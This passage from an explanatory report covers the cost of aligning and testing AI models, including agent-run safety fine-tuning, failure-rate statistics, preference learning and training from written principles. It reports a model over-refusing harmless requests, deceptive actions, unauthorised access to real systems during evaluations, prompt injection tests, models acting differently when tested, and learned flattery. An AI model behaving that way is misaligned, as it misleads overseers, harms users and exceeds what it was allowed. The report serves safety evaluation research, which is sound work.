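Much of the effort behind a small dataset goes into choosing it. In each of two other experiments, Chen and colleagues had 12 agents spend a week improving a larger open model on ten safety measures at once. Each agent had eight high-end GPUs, so about 16,000 GPU-hours were available per experiment. Scoring each candidate model took 548 audit conversations, so the agents' 340 scored attempts on one of the models, GLM-4-32B, took about 186,000.

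The number of training examples in the winning solution is almost no guide to how much work went into developing it. The same is true of the size of Anthropic's three-million-token set of ethical advice, which worked well only after Claude had rewritten the answers. Models now do some of this work, but someone still has to decide what counts as an improvement.

That decision is easy to get wrong. The GLM model with the highest safety score closed 48% of the gap, but the researchers rejected it because it refused harmless requests more often than the original model. The best model that passed all their checks closed 21.6%. If they had measured only safety, they would have chosen a less helpful model.

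Developers also have to decide which situations the examples should cover. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, a forum post by a former neural-network researcher, compares this to teaching a network to recognise forks. If every fork in training has three to five tines, the network may fail on one with two or six, however many photographs it has seen. The post recommends varying the decisions a model faces, such as whether to help a user copy the model's weights out of the developer's control. It also recommends varying details that shouldn't affect those decisions, such as the setting or the length of a conversation.

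Ten kinds of decision, 20 settings and five kinds of pressure make 1,000 combinations, so 2,400 examples would average fewer than three for each. If the model generalises well, a developer can leave out most combinations, but has to work out which ones are safe to omit. According to the post, including a small share of broader examples should be feasible, but it reports no experiment showing how many would be enough. It also warns that the training could backfire if it teaches a model conclusions about its goals that conflict with the rest of its training.

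Chen and colleagues found that variety mattered in the benchmarks too. In one run, the agents optimised for a single test of prompt injection, in which text that a model is processing contains hidden instructions. Their best method closed 71% of the gap on that test and 69% on a test with software tools. On two other prompt injection tests, it closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−12%). A developer could not have predicted these results from the score on the first test, and would have had to build or find the other tests to discover them.

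### Ruling out rare failures

Testing has a minimum cost that does not depend on how a developer trained the model. Suppose that a model fails on a share *p* of tasks, and that *n* test tasks are independent random draws from the tasks it will face in use. The chance that it passes every test is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a perfect result, at 95% confidence, we set this chance to 5%:

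(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

| Tests passed without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 200, the average size of a benchmark in the study by Chen and colleagues | 1 in 67 |
| 548, one of their larger audits | 1 in 183 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, whether the model trained on 2,400 examples or 36 million. A developer may need to rule out a rate this low, because at that rate a model that does ten million tasks a day would fail about ten times a day.

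Any failure in a test raises the upper bound on the true failure rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took two deceptive actions in about 52,000 prompts, which would be compatible with a true rate of up to 1 in 8,300 even if every prompt were an independent draw from real use.

Three million short conversations may be affordable, since a model can run and grade them. But some failures appear only in long tasks, as Mythos 5's attack did. At $4 an hour, three million one-hour tasks would cost $12 million, and three million two-day tasks would cost $576 million. A developer who then changed the model would have to repeat the trials, unless they could show that the old results still applied. Searching deliberately for failures can find them with far fewer trials, but a search that finds nothing doesn't provide a failure rate.

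Serious failures can be rare enough for ordinary tests to miss. Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents of unauthorised access to real systems, or about one per 47,000 transcripts. At that rate, a random sample of 548 transcripts would have about a 1% chance of including any incident. Anthropic later found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts with internet access that it had overlooked in the first search. The 3/*n* rule assumes that testers notice every failure. If they notice only half, they need twice as many trials for the same bound.

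The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is claim (c) in another form. Suppose that a model never fails on the kind of task in the tests, but that one real task in 1,000 is of a different kind, on which it fails 1% of the time. Its overall failure rate is then

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001,

or ten in a million. Three million perfect tests would seem to have ruled this out, and running more tests of the same kind would only increase the developer's false confidence.

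Such differences are hard to avoid. People use a model for new purposes after its release, and some look for prompts that make it misbehave. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in real work, as the experiments on Sonnet 4.5 suggested.

Test cases also aren't always independent. If a developer makes three million tests by rewording 1,000 scenarios, and the model responds the same way to every version of a scenario, the tests count as only 1,000 independent trials. A perfect result then rules out only failure rates above about 0.3%.

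### Imitation, preferences and principles

How much labelled behaviour a developer needs depends on how they supervise the model. Training by imitation now takes much less human labelling when the model already has the relevant ability. A few thousand demonstrations can change its style or correct a known failure, and the model can often write them itself. Teaching harder skills this way still takes more data, because reasoning errors decline slowly as examples are added. A demonstration also shows only what the assistant did, so several motives may explain it, and more demonstrations of the same kind will not distinguish between them.

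Preference learning may need fewer labels if the comparisons are chosen better. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind method that updates the assistant and its reward model after every 64 comparisons. New comparisons therefore always concern the assistant's current behaviour, which addresses the problem that led Meta to collect fresh labels every week. The reward model also estimates its own uncertainty by making several predictions of which response a person will prefer. When half the predictions strongly favour one response and half the other, a label shows which predictions to trust. A label would teach little when every prediction gives each response a 50% chance, because the two responses are probably about equally good.

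With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched a standard method that used 200,000. Asghari and colleagues expect a 1,000-fold reduction at a million comparisons, but they are extrapolating beyond their data. A reward model based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the human choices used as labels and also scored the results. The tenfold reduction is therefore good evidence that the method learns faster from consistent labels, but weaker evidence that it would do so with labels from people, who may be less consistent.

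Even if the reduction in labels holds for human raters, it doesn't make their judgements more accurate. If raters reward flattery, a more efficient method could learn to flatter them from fewer labels.

Training from written principles reduces the cost of each label the most, because a model can apply one document to any number of situations. Training the model on text about the principles before fine-tuning can also reduce the number of fine-tuning examples needed, by a factor of 10 to 60 in the best-known experiments. Anthropic now explains its principles as well as stating them. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to "generalize and apply broad principles" to use good judgement in new situations.

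People still have to write the principles, decide what should happen when they conflict, and check how a model interprets them. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic warns that the model's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". A mistake in wording a principle can also spread further than a contractor's mistake in labelling one response, because it can affect every label that a model derives from that principle. For example, if a principle about privacy overlooks recordings made in people's homes, a million labels based on it may repeat the omission.
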